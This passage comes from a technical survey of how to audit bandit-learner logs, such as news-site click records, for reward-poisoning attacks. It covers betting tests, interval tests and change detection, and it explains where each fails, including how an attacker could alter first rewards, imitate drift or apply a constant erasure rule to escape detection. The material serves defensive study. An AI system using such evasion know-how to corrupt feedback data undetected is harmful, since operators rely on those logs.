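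A smaller change takes much longer to detect. If the attacker erases only a sixth of the clicks, leaving an apparent click rate of 5%, the best bet needs about 3,200 displays. The bet on 3% would lower the score, because 5% is closer to the clean rate than to the suspected one. An auditor who doesn't know the size of the change can split the starting unit among several bets, since an average of e-values is also an e-value. For the same reason, the auditor can average the ten articles' final scores and report corruption if the average is at least 20, although if only one article were attacked, its score would have to reach nearly 200.

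### When nobody knows the click rate

Usually the auditor has no trustworthy click rate to bet against and can assume only that a clean article's rate is constant. The auditor can still test exchangeability, meaning that every order of the same rewards is equally likely. In an endless sequence of clicks and non-clicks, this is the same as assuming a constant click rate that may itself have been drawn at random. For finite data, exchangeability is weaker than independence. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) notes that shuffling a data set makes it exchangeable without making its entries independent. If an insider replaced one night's batch with 1,000 rows containing exactly 50 clicks in random order, a test of order within that batch would therefore have nothing to detect.

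The betting method fails at first. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, prove that no test martingale can gain money against this hypothesis, and neither can a game that is allowed to lose on average. To see why in the case of clicks, suppose the next bet multiplies the auditor's wealth by b₁ after a click and b₀ after a non-click. The bet must not be profitable on average at any constant click rate p, so p·b₁ + (1 − p)·b₀ must be at most 1 for every p between 0 and 1. Letting p approach 1 shows that b₁ is at most 1, and letting p approach 0 shows the same for b₀, so neither outcome can increase the auditor's wealth.

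#### Playing against every click rate at once

Ramdas and colleagues solve this by playing a separate game against each possible click rate and counting only the lowest wealth. The result has a simple form:

E = (average probability of the record under a set of alternatives) / (probability of the record under the best-fitting constant click rate).

The best-fitting click rate makes the record at least as probable as the true rate does, whatever the true rate is. The score is therefore never higher than the auditor's wealth in the game against the true rate. Because that game is fair, the score is an e-value whenever the learner stops. This makes it an e-process, although it is not a martingale. In the simplest example, the only alternative is that displays strictly alternate between non-click and click. A record that follows this pattern has a score of 16 after four displays and about 29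 after five, which is enough for an alarm.

The main version of the test uses alternatives in which the chance of a click depends on whether the previous display was clicked. For the dropped arm with 20 records, the score is only about 0.09, so the order of the records raises no alarm here, although it did in the permutation test.

This version can also detect a change in the success rate. Ramdas and colleagues simulated 5,000 rewards with a success rate of 10% followed by 5,000 with a rate of 40%, and the score rose above 10^20. The change is detectable because successes are more common in the second half, so across the whole sequence a success is more likely after another success (34%) than after a failure (22%).

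The signal is far weaker on the news site. By a rough calculation, if an article's click rate drops from 6% to 5% halfway through, the test needs around 200 million displays to detect it. Ramdas and colleagues also describe a version for sudden changes, which tests whether two click rates, one before a given point and one after, fit the data better than the best single rate. If the auditor guesses the right point, this version needs about 57,000 displays, half of them before the change. The auditor can also spread bets over many possible dates with a modest loss of sensitivity. A test aimed at the wrong kind of corruption, however, may be useless in practice.

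No test can detect every departure from exchangeability. If only the first reward came from a different distribution, no one can tell from the rest of the log. An attacker who falsifies only the first few clicks on an article may therefore escape any test based on the order of the clicks.

#### Hiding some of the data from the bettor

Vladimir Vovk takes another approach, which he reviews in *Testing randomness* (2019). The auditor converts each reward into a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual the reward is compared with the arm's rewards so far, breaking ties at random. Suppose an article has had 60 clicks in 999 displays. The auditor draws the next p-value at random between 0.06 and 1 if the next display brings no click, and between 0 and 0.061 if it brings one. In exchangeable data, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly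 algorithm* (2024) uses this property to show that betting against them is fair. If an attacker starts to erase clicks, low p-values become rarer, and an auditor who has bet on high ones gains.

The auditor can win this game because the bets depend only on the p-values, while the impossibility result concerns a bettor who sees the rewards. *Betting on Moments* (2026), which develops new ways to bet on these p-values, gives the same reason for withholding the raw data from the bettor.

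Conformal betting is fair only if the decision to stop, like the bets, depends only on the p-values. In a bandit log, though, the learner stops choosing an arm because of its actual rewards. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas (2024) simulated clean data with a success rate of 30% and stopped each run at the first five failures in a row, much as a learner might give up on an arm. Over 10,000 runs, the average wealth from conformal betting was 1.39. An e-value can average at most 1 on clean data, so this wealth was not an e-value. The e-process from Ramdas and colleagues averaged 0.25.

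*Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) proposes a simpler game that also works for rewards other than clicks. The auditor groups the rewards into pairs and bets on both members of a pair at once. At any constant click rate, a click followed by a non-click is as likely as the reverse. But this game can also fail when the learner drops an arm after a non-click. If the auditor bets everything on "click, then non-click" whenever the two rewards differ, the opposite pair never appears in the log, because the learner stops pulling the arm after the non-click. For an arm with a 90% click rate, the auditor's average final wealth is then about 1.47.

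Both kinds of betting still give valid alarms. By Ville's inequality, the wealth reaches 20 at any point in at most 5% of clean stacks, however many cards the learner turns over. The auditor can report corruption if the wealth ever reached 20, but can't treat the final wealth as an e-value and average it with other e-values.

Choe and Ramdas give a repair for that as well. If the highest wealth so far is M, then

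(M − 1 − log M) / (log M)²

is a valid e-value whenever the learner stops. A peak of 1,000 becomes a score of about 21. This also helps with a temporary attack, after which an ordinary score can rise and then fall back as clean records accumulate.

These guarantees limit the chance of even one false alarm over the whole life of a log. A site that runs its monitor for years and investigates each alarm may instead need a limit on how often false alarms occur. Vovk describes conformal versions of two standard monitoring procedures, CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts, along with results that give such limits.

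### What the stack assumes

All these tests remain valid when the auditor doesn't know the learning algorithm, but they can also raise a false alarm when the stack describes clean rewards poorly.

Each stack must keep the same distribution throughout. A news article's click rate falls as the article gets stale, so even a test that works perfectly will detect drift as well as corruption. The learner can also cause drift. If it learns to show a football report mainly to football fans, the report's click rate will rise. If the log contains selection probabilities, the auditor can use methods that allow for changing averages. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses such logs to estimate how well a different rule for choosing arms would have done. Its confidence sequences remain valid when the data come from an adaptive learner and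 the averages vary over time. The auditor can't determine from these estimates alone whether a change was genuine.

The arms must also not interfere with one another. A reader who has read one report of a match is less likely to click on another, so the second article's rewards depend on what the learner showed earlier and are not fixed before it starts. Repeat visits by the same reader cause a similar problem because that reader's responses are not independent.

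Finally, the log must contain every reward. Delayed rewards are harmless if the auditor waits for them and sorts the records by time of display. But many sites record a click within seconds and a non-click only after waiting long enough to rule out a click. If the auditor cuts off such a log at midnight and drops the unfinished rows, the last few minutes will contain too high a proportion of clicks. A tracking fault that loses some clicks but no non-clicks does more lasting damage. If it starts halfway through the log, the remaining rewards look the same as if an attacker had started erasing clicks at that point.

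## Testing whether each arm's rewards come from one distribution

A homogeneity test checks whether a series of measurements all come from one distribution. Hydrologists have used such tests since at least the 1980s to look for breaks in rainfall records. Wang and colleagues presented one for bandits at the AAAI conference in 2024. It needs only the sequence of rewards on each arm, so it can be run on even the least detailed kind of log.

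### The interval test

After every new reward on an arm, the auditor averages all the arm's recorded rewards so far and draws an interval around the result. With n rewards on the arm and K arms in all, the interval extends on either side by

β(n) = √( (2σ²/n)·log(π²Kn²/(3δ)) ).

This is the radius from Liu and Shroff's attack. The auditor must know σ, an upper limit on the noise, and chooses δ. The auditor reports corruption if the intervals of any one arm ever have no point in common.

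Suppose there are ten arms, σ is 0.1 and δ is 5%. An arm's first reward is 1.00, which gives an interval from 0.64 to 1.36. If the average after 100 rewards is 0.70, the new interval runs from 0.644 to 0.756 and overlaps the first. If the average is 0.50, the new interval ends at 0.556, below the first interval, so the auditor raises an alarm.

For each arm, the auditor only needs to store the highest lower end and the lowest upper end of the intervals, because intervals on a line have a common point whenever each pair of them overlaps. When an alarm is raised, the auditor also learns which arm triggered it and two moments between which that arm's average moved too far.

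The false alarm rate is at most δ. Wang and colleagues state the key bound without proof, but Jun and colleagues prove it in the appendix to their attack paper, using the same argument that gave the time-uniform bound for clicks above. By Hoeffding's inequality, the interval after n rewards misses the arm's true average with probability at most 6δ/(π²Kn²). These probabilities sum to δ over all n and all K arms, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its arm's true average. All of an arm's intervals then share that point, so the test raises no alarm, whichever learner chose the arms.

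In practice, the false-alarm rate should be much lower than δ. For ten arms with normally distributed rewards and δ = 5%, the exact probabilities of a miss add up to only about 0.5%, and a miss causes an alarm only if the interval that missed fails to overlap some other interval. This conservatism also lowers the test's power.

### What the detection guarantees need

The test's power depends on the learner. Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for UCB1 that depends on a single number, r₁, the first recorded reward of the first arm the learner tries (arm 1).

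If the alarm has not gone off, every later interval of arm 1 overlaps the first one, so the arm's average after N₁ records is above r₁ − β(1) − β(N₁). UCB1 adds an exploration bonus of 3σ√(log t / N₁) to this average. The bonus is larger than β(N₁) once t exceeds (π²K/(3δ))^(2/5), or about 13 rounds for ten arms and δ = 5%. From then on, the attacker cannot push arm 1's score down to r₁ − β(1) without setting off the alarm.

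The target's score, meanwhile, falls towards its true average μ_target as its bonus shrinks. An attacker who spends C in total can raise the target's average by at most C divided by its number of records. Suppose r₁ − β(1) is above μ_target by a margin g. The learner will then go back to arm 1 after a limited number of target choices. Lemma 3 of the paper puts the limit, with probability at least 1 − 1/T³, at

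max( 3C/g, 81σ²·log T/g², (π²K/(3δ))^(2/5) ).

With ten arms, 10,000 rounds, σ = 0.1 and g = 0.36, the middle term is about 57. To get the target chosen in nearly all 10,000 rounds, an attacker must raise the first term to nearly 10,000, which takes a total change of about 1,200. The change needed per round stays the same as the log grows, whereas the attacks described earlier need almost no change per round in a long log.

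Corollary 1 turns this into a detection probability. Take any attack that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε at a cost of o(T), and any fixed margin Δ₀ above zero. In a long enough log, the test detects the attack with a probability of at least about

1 − ε − P(r₁ ≤ μ_target + β(1) + Δ₀).

The last term is small only if arm 1 is much better than the target. With ten arms and σ = 0.1, it is below 5% if arm 1's true average exceeds the target's by about 0.61 + Δ₀, which is more than six times σ.

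The argument uses the first reward because every log has one, no matter when the attack began. But one reward gives little information about an arm, which is why β(1) is so large. If arm 1 had n clean rewards before the attack, the same argument works with their average in place of r₁ and β(n) in place of β(1).

#### Whether the first reward is genuine

Wang and colleagues describe the first reward, r₁, as "out of anyone's control". Their proofs of Lemma 3 and Corollary 1 use the recorded reward, so both results hold even if the attacker altered it. But to show that detection is likely when arm 1 is much better than the target, they treat r₁ as a draw from arm 1's true distribution, which requires that the attacker has not altered it. The appendix states such an assumption only in the proof of a later theorem, where the attacker "does not attack for the first pull of each arm".

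If an attacker lowers r₁ far enough, the last term in the formula equals one and the guarantee disappears. Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB meets the assumption because it starts only after the learner has tried every arm once. Their attack on epsilon-greedy can alter first rewards, and so can Liu and Shroff's attack, which Wang and colleagues list among those the corollary covers. When an arm and the target have one record each, Liu and Shroff's formula sets the arm's first recorded reward 2β(1) below the target's. The corollary then guarantees nothing, although the test may still detect the attack.

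#### Other learners

Epsilon-greedy has no bonus to offset the radius, so the proof relies on random exploration to collect enough records on arm 1. The resulting bound has the same form but much larger constants. For ten arms, σ = 0.1 and g = 0.36, one term is about 4 million times log T even with the least exploration the lemma allows, so the bound is uninformative for logs shorter than tens of millions of rounds.

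Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of learners whose own randomness is limited, provided r₁ exceeds the target's true average by more than 2β(1). They also construct a learner with logarithmic regret that an attacker can steer without being detected, so no guarantee of this kind can cover every learner.

### The simulations

Wang and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. They ran Jun and colleagues' attack with 10 arms for 10,000 rounds and with 30 arms for 20,000 rounds, repeating each experiment 20 times. The rewards were normally distributed with σ = 0.1, and δ was 5%. The arms' true averages came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Across ten bandit problems, the gap between arm 1 and the target doubled from one problem to the next, from β(1)/8 to 64β(1). With 10 arms, that range was about 0.045 to 23.

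The test detected the attack on UCB with high probability, and the number of arms and rounds had almost no effect on detection. It usually raised an alarm soon after the learner had tried each arm once.

The attack's formula explains this timing better than Corollary 1 does. After one reward from each arm, UCB picks the arm with the highest first reward. If that arm isn't the target, the attacker lowers its next reward until its average is at least 2β(1) below the target's first reward, and therefore at least 2β(1) below its own first reward. The arm's first two intervals overlap only if the two averages differ by less than β(1) + β(2), which is smaller than 2β(1). If the attacker and the auditor use the same δ, the test always raises an alarm at this point, however small the true gap. The test catches the attack because the attack changes one reward by far more than it needs to, and an attacker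 who knew about the test could be more careful.

The epsilon-greedy simulations are less informative because the learner chose mostly at random. It explored with probability min(1, 500K/t), so with ten arms it chose at random for the first 5,000 of its 10,000 rounds. Over the whole run, an average of about 85% of its choices were random with ten arms, and about 97% with 30 arms. The alarms were more spread out than for UCB, but most still came soon after the learner had tried every arm.

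Even if the test detected the attack in all 20 repetitions, its true miss rate could be as high as about 14%. Wang and colleagues also report no runs on clean data, so the only evidence on false alarms is the proof. The simulated arms were unusually easy to distinguish, because their true averages typically differed by more than ten times the noise. On the news site, the gap between the best article and the target is about a twentieth of the noise.

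### Why clicks are harder

The table shows the radius for ten arms and δ = 5%. For clicks, σ = ½ is valid at any click rate. The last column gives a narrower interval designed for clicks, explained below.

| Records on the arm | β(n), σ = 0.1 | β(n), clicks (σ = ½) | Interval designed for clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.80 | 0.15% to 100%, after one click |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.28 | 0.2% to 28%, at a recorded rate of 6% |
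| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 2.4% to 12.0%, at 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.0071 | 0.035 | 4.5% to 7.8%, at 6% |
| 100,000 | 0.0024 | 0.012 | 5.4% to 6.6%, at 6% |

If σ is ½, the detection guarantees in Lemma 3 and Corollary 1 never apply to a click log. In the first row, they require r₁ to be more than 1.80 above the target's true average, but a click counts as only 1. The radius grows with the number of arms and is above 1 even with two arms and δ = ½.

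The false alarm bound still holds, but the test has little power. After 10,000 displays the radius is 3.5 percentage points, so the test misses a drop of 1.5 points. An alarm requires two averages at least 7 points apart, and no article on the news site has a click rate that high. An attacker could therefore erase every click on an article and still escape detection at that stage.

#### Narrower intervals

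Much of this weakness comes from setting σ to its worst-case value of ½. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance instead. With 10,000 displays, a click rate of 6% and the same division of δ, the version in Wang and colleagues' appendix reduces the radius from 3.5 to about 1.8 percentage points. But the variance of clicks depends on the click rate, which the auditor doesn't know.

Replacing ½ in the original formula with the estimated standard deviation, about 0.24 for this article, would break the false alarm bound. β(1) would be 0.86, so if the first display got a click, the first interval would begin at 0.14. Within a few hundred displays, the later intervals would lie entirely below 0.14. A clean article gets a click on its first display 6% of the time, so this article alone would push the false alarm rate above 5%.

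A bound for clicks avoids the problem by checking each possible click rate p separately. If the recorded click rate after n displays is m, the auditor keeps p in the interval as long as

n·[ m·log(m/p) + (1 − m)·log((1 − m)/(1 − p)) ] < log(π²Kn²/(3δ)).

The expression in square brackets measures how badly p fits the recorded rate. Chernoff's inequality gives the same error probability for each n as before, so the same proof shows that the false alarm rate is still at most δ.

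The gain is large. The next table shows roughly how many displays of a 6% article the test needs, including those before the change, if the change comes at the best moment for the auditor and the recorded rates match their expected values.

| Change in the article's click rate | With σ = ½ | With the interval for clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 6% to 0% | 59,000 | 5,300 |
| 6% to 3% | 263,000 | 41,000 |
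| 6% to 5% | 2.7 million | 520,000 |

For the drop from 6% to 5%, the betting test that compares two click rates needs about 57,000 displays if the auditor guesses the date of the change, so it is still nine times as sensitive as the interval test. The interval test compares running averages, which mix old and new records. If an article has had 100,000 displays at 6% and then 10,000 at 5%, its running average has fallen only to 5.91%. But the interval test doesn't require the auditor to guess the date or size of the change.

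### Which attacks the test can detect

The test suits attacks that begin after an arm has a clean history and then change its average sharply, such as the fake ratings that Zeng and colleagues inject. In their simulation with films, each rival film has 346 genuine ratings when the attacker starts. The fake ratings must bring the rival's average more than 0.3 below the target's, because otherwise UCB's bonus would lead the learner to choose the rival again. If the rival was originally rated at least as highly as the target, its running average falls by more than 0.3, while the two radii add up to at most 0.30 even with σ = ½. By this calculation, the test would raise an alarm by the time the attacker has added all the fake ratings.

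Zeng and colleagues designed the small-batch version of their attack because many bad reviews at once might trigger an anomaly detector. Small batches wouldn't help the attack evade the interval test, because the running average ends up at the same value either way. Their model has no detector, and they list anomaly detection and auditing of individual arms as future work.

False successes can be even easier to detect. In the earlier example of an attack on a stored log, the attacker gives the target about 82,000 false successes before the learner goes live. If the target's stored record contains only successes, roughly 2,300 genuine displays with few clicks would be enough to trigger an alarm.

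Liu and Shroff's attack is a borderline case. Its altered rewards climb over time, so the intervals can eventually separate. By a rough calculation with ten arms and σ = 0.1, this takes 15 to 30 records on the altered arm. A learner that has mostly stopped choosing that arm may not collect that many.

The shortage of records is a general problem, because a successful attack makes the learner avoid the arms whose rewards were corrupted. When an arm has only two records, their average has to move by at least 6.4σ to trigger an alarm. Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB moves it that far, but an attack that changes the rewards less might not. An auditor can't solve this by waiting for more records, since the learner rarely returns to the arm.

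Short attacks on arms with long records also go undetected. If someone erases all the clicks from the next 1,000 displays of an article that has already been displayed 100,000 times, its running average falls from 6% to about 5.94%, a change far too small for either kind of interval to detect.

The test also misses an attack that changes all of an arm's rewards in the same way from the start, however large the changes are. If an attacker erases every click on an article from the first display, all its running averages are zero, so every interval contains zero and the arm passes the test. A person would find 10,000 displays without a click implausible, but only by comparison with what other articles usually get.

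## Separating corruption from ordinary change

A news article's click rate usually falls because the news is old. Suppose the click rate of a site's best article drops from 6% to 4.5%. Readers may have lost interest, or someone may have started erasing each click with probability one quarter. Any given sequence of recorded clicks has the same probability under both explanations, so no test of that article's rewards can tell them apart. A test can show that the rate changed and roughly when, but the auditor needs other evidence to argue that an attacker changed it.

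Real click rates change often. In *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit*, Cao, Wen and colleagues (2018) calculated the click rates of six articles from Yahoo's front-page data for every half-day over five days. Even after they ignored movements of less than one percentage point, at least one article's rate changed at eight of the nine boundaries between half-days. Some of these changes may be sampling noise, but an auditor who treated every change as an attack would have reported one nearly every half-day.

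### Finding and dating a change

The interval test compares running averages, which react slowly to a change. A more sensitive method is the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR), which compares two explanations of an article's record. Either the click rate was constant throughout, or it had one value up to some display s and another value afterwards. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, give a version for clicks. For each possible s, the auditor calculates

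Z(s) = s·d(m₁, m) + (n − s)·d(m₂, m),

where n is the number of displays, m₁ and m₂ are the recorded click rates before and after s, and m is the overall rate. The function d(x, y) = x·log(x/y) + (1 − x)·log((1 − x)/(1 − y)) is the measure of misfit from the interval designed for clicks. The auditor takes the largest Z(s) and raises an alarm if it reaches a threshold.

Suppose an article gets 1,200 clicks in its first 20,000 displays (6%) and 900 in the next 20,000 (4.5%). The overall rate is 5.25%. Splitting the record at the true change gives

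Z = 20,000 × 0.000542 + 20,000 × 0.000593 ≈ 22.7.

Splitting the record after 10,000 or 30,000 displays gives a Z of only 7.3 or 7.8, so the position of the peak also shows when the change happened. Z is a natural logarithm, so a value of 22.7 means the record is about seven billion times as probable with two click rates as with one.

That sounds conclusive, but the auditor picked the date and both rates after seeing the data, and may repeat the test after every display. Besson and colleagues prove that an article's false alarm rate over all sample sizes is at most δ if the threshold is

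2·f(½·log(3n√n/δ)) + 6·log(1 + log n),

where f(x) is roughly x + 4·log(1 + x + √(2x)). For ten articles with δ = 0.5% each, the threshold after 40,000 displays is about 60, so the example raises no alarm. Besson and colleagues found this threshold somewhat conservative in simulations and recommend log(n√n/δ) in practice. That comes to 21.2 here, and the example just passes it, but without a proven false alarm rate.

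The proved bound holds for all n at once, so by the reward-stack argument it also holds no matter which learner chose the arms. Besson and colleagues report that the published analysis of CUSUM-UCB, an earlier change-detecting learner, made a mistake on this point by applying Hoeffding's inequality to a random number of observations.

The delay depends heavily on how much clean data came before the change. The table shows roughly how many displays at 4.5% the test needs if the recorded rates match their expected values.

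| Displays at 6% before the change | Delay with the recommended threshold | Delay with the proved threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | no alarm, however long the log | no alarm, however long the log |
| 20,000 | 17,500 | no alarm, however long the log |
| 200,000 | 11,500 | 34,000 |

In the first row, Z cannot rise much above 12, because 5,000 displays are too few to establish that the rate used to be 6%. This helps an attacker who starts early. When the rate falls from 6% to 5% at the best moment for the auditor, the GLR needs about 93,000 displays in all with the recommended threshold and 270,000 with the proved one, compared with 520,000 for the interval test.

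Detecting a fall in an article's click rate requires displays of that article, and a learner that notices the fall will display it less. Change-detecting learners address this by trying every arm regularly, which an auditor with a stored log can't do. Even these forced trials may not be enough. In one of Besson and colleagues' simulations, the click rate of a single arm changed by at least 30 percentage points on four occasions in 20,000 rounds, but their learner raised only about two alarms per run. A rival method, CUSUM with a sensitive setting, raised about 28 alarms in a run of 100,000 rounds with the same four changes, so most of its alarms were false.

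Cao and colleagues use a simpler test that compares the older and newer halves of an arm's last 800 rewards. With their settings for the Yahoo data, the test signals a change only if the two halves differ by at least about 107 clicks out of 400, or 27 percentage points. Every change in that data was smaller than 10 points, so the test could hardly ever have detected one. The learner still had about half the regret of the best competitor. Good performance by a change-detecting learner is therefore weak evidence that its detector works.

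To limit how often false alarms occur, an auditor can start a new bet at every display and add up the scores. While the click rate is constant, the expected total is at most the number of displays so far. If the auditor raises an alarm when the total reaches one million, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least a million displays. In *E-detectors* (2022), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, who also derived the bias formula for bandit averages, use e-values to detect changes without assuming a particular reward distribution. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers the auditor's usual situation, where the reward distribution is unknown both before and after the change.

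### Tests for "adversarial" rewards

Some learners test whether their rewards are stochastic, meaning that each arm keeps a fixed distribution, or adversarial. This test sounds like it could do the auditor's job. Bubeck and Slivkins posed the problem in *The Best of Both Worlds* in 2012, and Auer and Chiang improved on their solution in 2016. These learners first assume fixed distributions, which lets them learn quickly. They keep checking new rewards against what they have learned, and if the rewards deviate too far, they switch permanently to a slower method that works for any sequence of rewards.

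In this literature, "adversarial" means only that the rewards may follow any sequence, whether or not anyone chose it. An article that goes stale is adversarial in this sense, so the test will respond to it as it would to an attack.

Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, extend the method to systems that show several items and learn only which one the user picked. Their learner fills the available places with copies of just two arms, so each round becomes a comparison between them. It first compares every pair a fixed number of times and records the win rate p̂ as a baseline. Suppose one arm then wins W of the next n comparisons (after a correction for the duplicate copies). The learner abandons its assumption of fixed preferences if

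|W − n·p̂| > τ·(√n + 1), with τ = √(8·log(K²T²/δ)).

To bound the false alarm rate, Akash and colleagues split the deviation into two parts. If p is the true win rate,

W − n·p̂ = (W − n·p) + n·(p − p̂).

The first part is random variation in the later comparisons. It grows roughly in proportion to √n, and Freedman's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but accounts for the variance, shows that it stays below the threshold with high probability. The second part comes from the error in the baseline and grows in proportion to n, so it must eventually exceed a threshold that grows like √n. The proof rules this out only for up to about log² T later comparisons of a pair, but the paper claims the result for all n up to T.

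The gap may not matter much for the learner. With ten arms, a million rounds and the paper's choice of δ = 1/T², each baseline has 244 comparisons. For two evenly matched arms, a baseline error of one standard deviation is about 3.2 percentage points. An error that size would trigger a false alarm only after about 470,000 further comparisons of the same pair, and the learner would rarely make that many. But an auditor who applied the same rule to an article with many records and a short baseline could get false alarms. The GLR avoids this problem by estimating the earlier rate from all the records before the suspected change.

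The test is also insensitive. After 10,000 further comparisons in the same example, the learner reacts only if the win rate has moved by about 22 percentage points. Missing smaller shifts adds little to the learner's regret, but an attacker on the news site needs a shift of only one point.

### Learners that expect change

Even a learner designed for changing rewards may not recover from an attack. Ma and Zhou, for example, successfully attacked Exp3, which is a learner of this kind.

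*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş, 2026) studies a related trick in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The follower is a UCB learner whose rewards depend on what the leader does. The leader first plays a strategy that gives the follower high rewards for one option. Once the follower has learned to prefer that option, the leader switches to a strategy that makes the option worse for the follower and better for the leader. A publisher could do something similar by running a good article under a link until the site promotes it, then replacing the article with a page of adverts. The log would contain only genuine clicks, even though the publisher made the change deliberately.

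In a simulated game built to suit the deception, with 200,000 rounds and five runs, the leader gained about 55,000 units more than it would have by playing the standard equilibrium. Against a follower with a change-point test, it lost about 500, because the follower stayed with the bad option for only three rounds. A follower using Exp3 also left the bad option quickly, but the leader still came out about 83,000 units ahead on average, though results varied widely between runs. Kocabay and colleagues say that further experiments should vary the noise and test followers with change-point detectors more widely. Three rounds is far fewer than the thousands of displays needed to detect a fall from 6% to 4.5%, presumably because the game's rewards changed much more sharply relative to the noise.

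Change detection also gives an attacker something new to exploit. Besson and colleagues' learner discards an arm's history after an alarm, or every arm's history in one version. If an article has had 60 clicks in 1,000 displays, about 300 fake non-clicks in a row would set off their test at the recommended threshold. In the version that resets every arm, all ten articles would then have empty records, and a few false entries could again have a large effect.

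### Evidence that can point to an attacker

It is useful to compare the articles that changed with those that didn't. Besson and colleagues note that an outside event may change every arm at once, while other changes affect only a few. Liu and Shroff's attack, for example, lowers the rewards of the target's rivals but not those of the target. If each of ten articles independently had an even chance of falling in a given week, exactly one would not fall in only about 1% of weeks. But articles don't fall independently. Nine reports on a football tournament will all lose readers when it ends, while a recipe on the same page keeps its readers. The newest article can also look like an attacker's target because everything older has declined. The comparison is therefore more informative among articles of similar age and topic. It can still miss an attack that raises the target's rewards, because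 the target's record then changes too.

Timing can also help. Zeng and colleagues' attacker starts on each rival film after the same number of genuine ratings, so the breaks come at the same point in each film's record but on different dates. A major news event would instead cause breaks in several articles' records at the same hour, after very different numbers of displays. An auditor can line up the breaks by date and by number of displays to see which fits better. But a better fit by displays could also come from readers tiring of a headline after seeing it several times.

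A fall in an article's click rate just after the learner starts to favour it is suspicious, because several attacks respond to the learner's choices. But the learner can also cause such a fall by showing the article to the whole site after showing it only to a small group of keen readers.

The auditor can also look for the same change elsewhere. If an article's click rate falls from 6% to 4.5% on the front page but stays at 6% in the site's email newsletter, lost interest is a less likely explanation. An attacker inside the front page's data pipeline would produce this pattern, but so would a tracking fault there, a redesign that made the headline smaller, or an audience of regular visitors who had already read the story. The newsletter is a poor comparison if its clicks pass through the same pipeline, because the attacker could alter both. Randomised comparison traffic removes some of these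 doubts, and account records may show who supplied the suspicious feedback.

Agreement between these signs strengthens the case for corruption only if they don't share an innocent cause. A front-page redesign that moved every article except one would explain two of the signs, because it would leave one article unchanged and wouldn't affect the newsletter. An attacker who knows what the auditor compares can also imitate drift, for example by erasing clicks gradually and starting at the same hour on every rival article.

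None of these studies measured how often such comparisons flag drift as an attack, or miss an attack, on a real log. Cao and colleagues measured regret on the Yahoo data, while Besson and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Kocabay and colleagues ran simulations. An auditor could estimate a method's power against click erasure by erasing known clicks from a copy of an old log and counting how many erasures the method finds. Measuring false alarms would require an old log that the auditor knew to be clean.

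## Corruption that reward sequences cannot reveal, and what verified rewards add

If an article's click rate falls halfway through a log, the auditor can see that something changed, but there is no change to find if an attacker falsifies the article's clicks by the same rule from the first display. The log then looks exactly like an honest log from a site where the article has a different click rate, so no test of the chosen arms and recorded rewards can tell the two apart.

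### Why a constant rule leaves no trace

Suppose the genuine rewards of each arm come from a fixed distribution, and the attacker alters them with a random rule, such as erasing each click with probability one quarter. The rule can differ between arms, but for each arm it stays the same throughout the log and is applied independently to each reward. The recorded rewards of arm a are then independent draws from a new distribution, in which a reward r has probability G(r | a). On the news site, the example rule would lower the best article's click rate from a steady 6% to a steady 4.5%.

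The probability of a whole log, with arms a₁, a₂, … and recorded rewards r₁, r₂, …, is a product:

π(a₁) · G(r₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁, r₁) · G(r₂ | a₂) · …

Here π is the probability that the learner chooses an arm, given the log so far. The learner receives only the recorded rewards, so it responds to them the same way whether or not they are genuine.

Suppose a second site runs the same learner and has no attacker, but its genuine rewards follow G. The probability of a log on this site is the same product, factor by factor. Every possible log is therefore as likely on the attacked site as on the clean one.

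Any test of the log will raise an alarm equally often on both sites. That frequency is the test's power on the attacked site and its false alarm rate on the clean site. So if an auditor keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% on every clean site, the test will detect this attack at most 5% of the time. Collecting more data or knowing the learning rule doesn't change this limit.

The proof depends on the words "every clean site". If the auditor knows from another source that the article's true click rate is 6%, they can rule out the second site, and the proof no longer applies. They can't learn that rate from the order and values of the recorded clicks.

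The attack also works, because lowering the best article's recorded rate to 4.5% makes the 5% target look better. The attacker can do the same to any other article above 5%. By the argument of Jun and colleagues, a learner with logarithmic regret will then choose non-target articles only on the order of log T times.

### What the attacker doesn't know at the first reward

Wang and colleagues proved that, for UCB1, if arm 1 is much better than the target, their interval test will probably detect any attack that nearly always succeeds and changes the rewards by only a small total amount. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward of arm 1 is such an attack, yet the test detects it with probability at most δ, which seems to contradict the guarantee.

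The two results are compatible because the guarantee depends on r₁, the first recorded reward of arm 1. Suppose there are ten arms with σ = 0.1, arm 1's true average is 1, and the target's is 0. If the attacker subtracts 1.5 from every reward of arm 1, r₁ is about −0.5. The guarantee is informative only when r₁ is more than 0.36 above the target's average, so it is uninformative here.

But the attacker would have to know from the start that subtracting 1.5 is enough. Wang and colleagues put no upper limit on the arms' averages, so the gap could be 2, and the attacker has seen no rewards from the target when the learner first tries arm 1. If the attacker waits until it can estimate the gap, arm 1 will already have genuine rewards on record, and the interval test checks for the later drop. No fixed subtraction works on all sites, though a larger one would work on more of them and would alter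 the rewards more.

With clicks, the attacker doesn't need to know the gap, because no reward can be lower than zero. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) analyses an attacker who records zero whenever the learner chooses an arm other than the target. Against a learner with logarithmic regret, the expected number of falsified rewards is at most of order (K − 1)·log T/μ², where μ is the target's true average reward. The attacker applies the same rule from the first record, so by the proof above, the log has exactly the same distribution as the clean log of a site where nobody ever clicks on nine of the ten articles.

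Erasing a smaller fraction is less conspicuous, but the attacker then needs some idea of how popular the articles are, which a former employee may well have.

### Attacks built to pass one test

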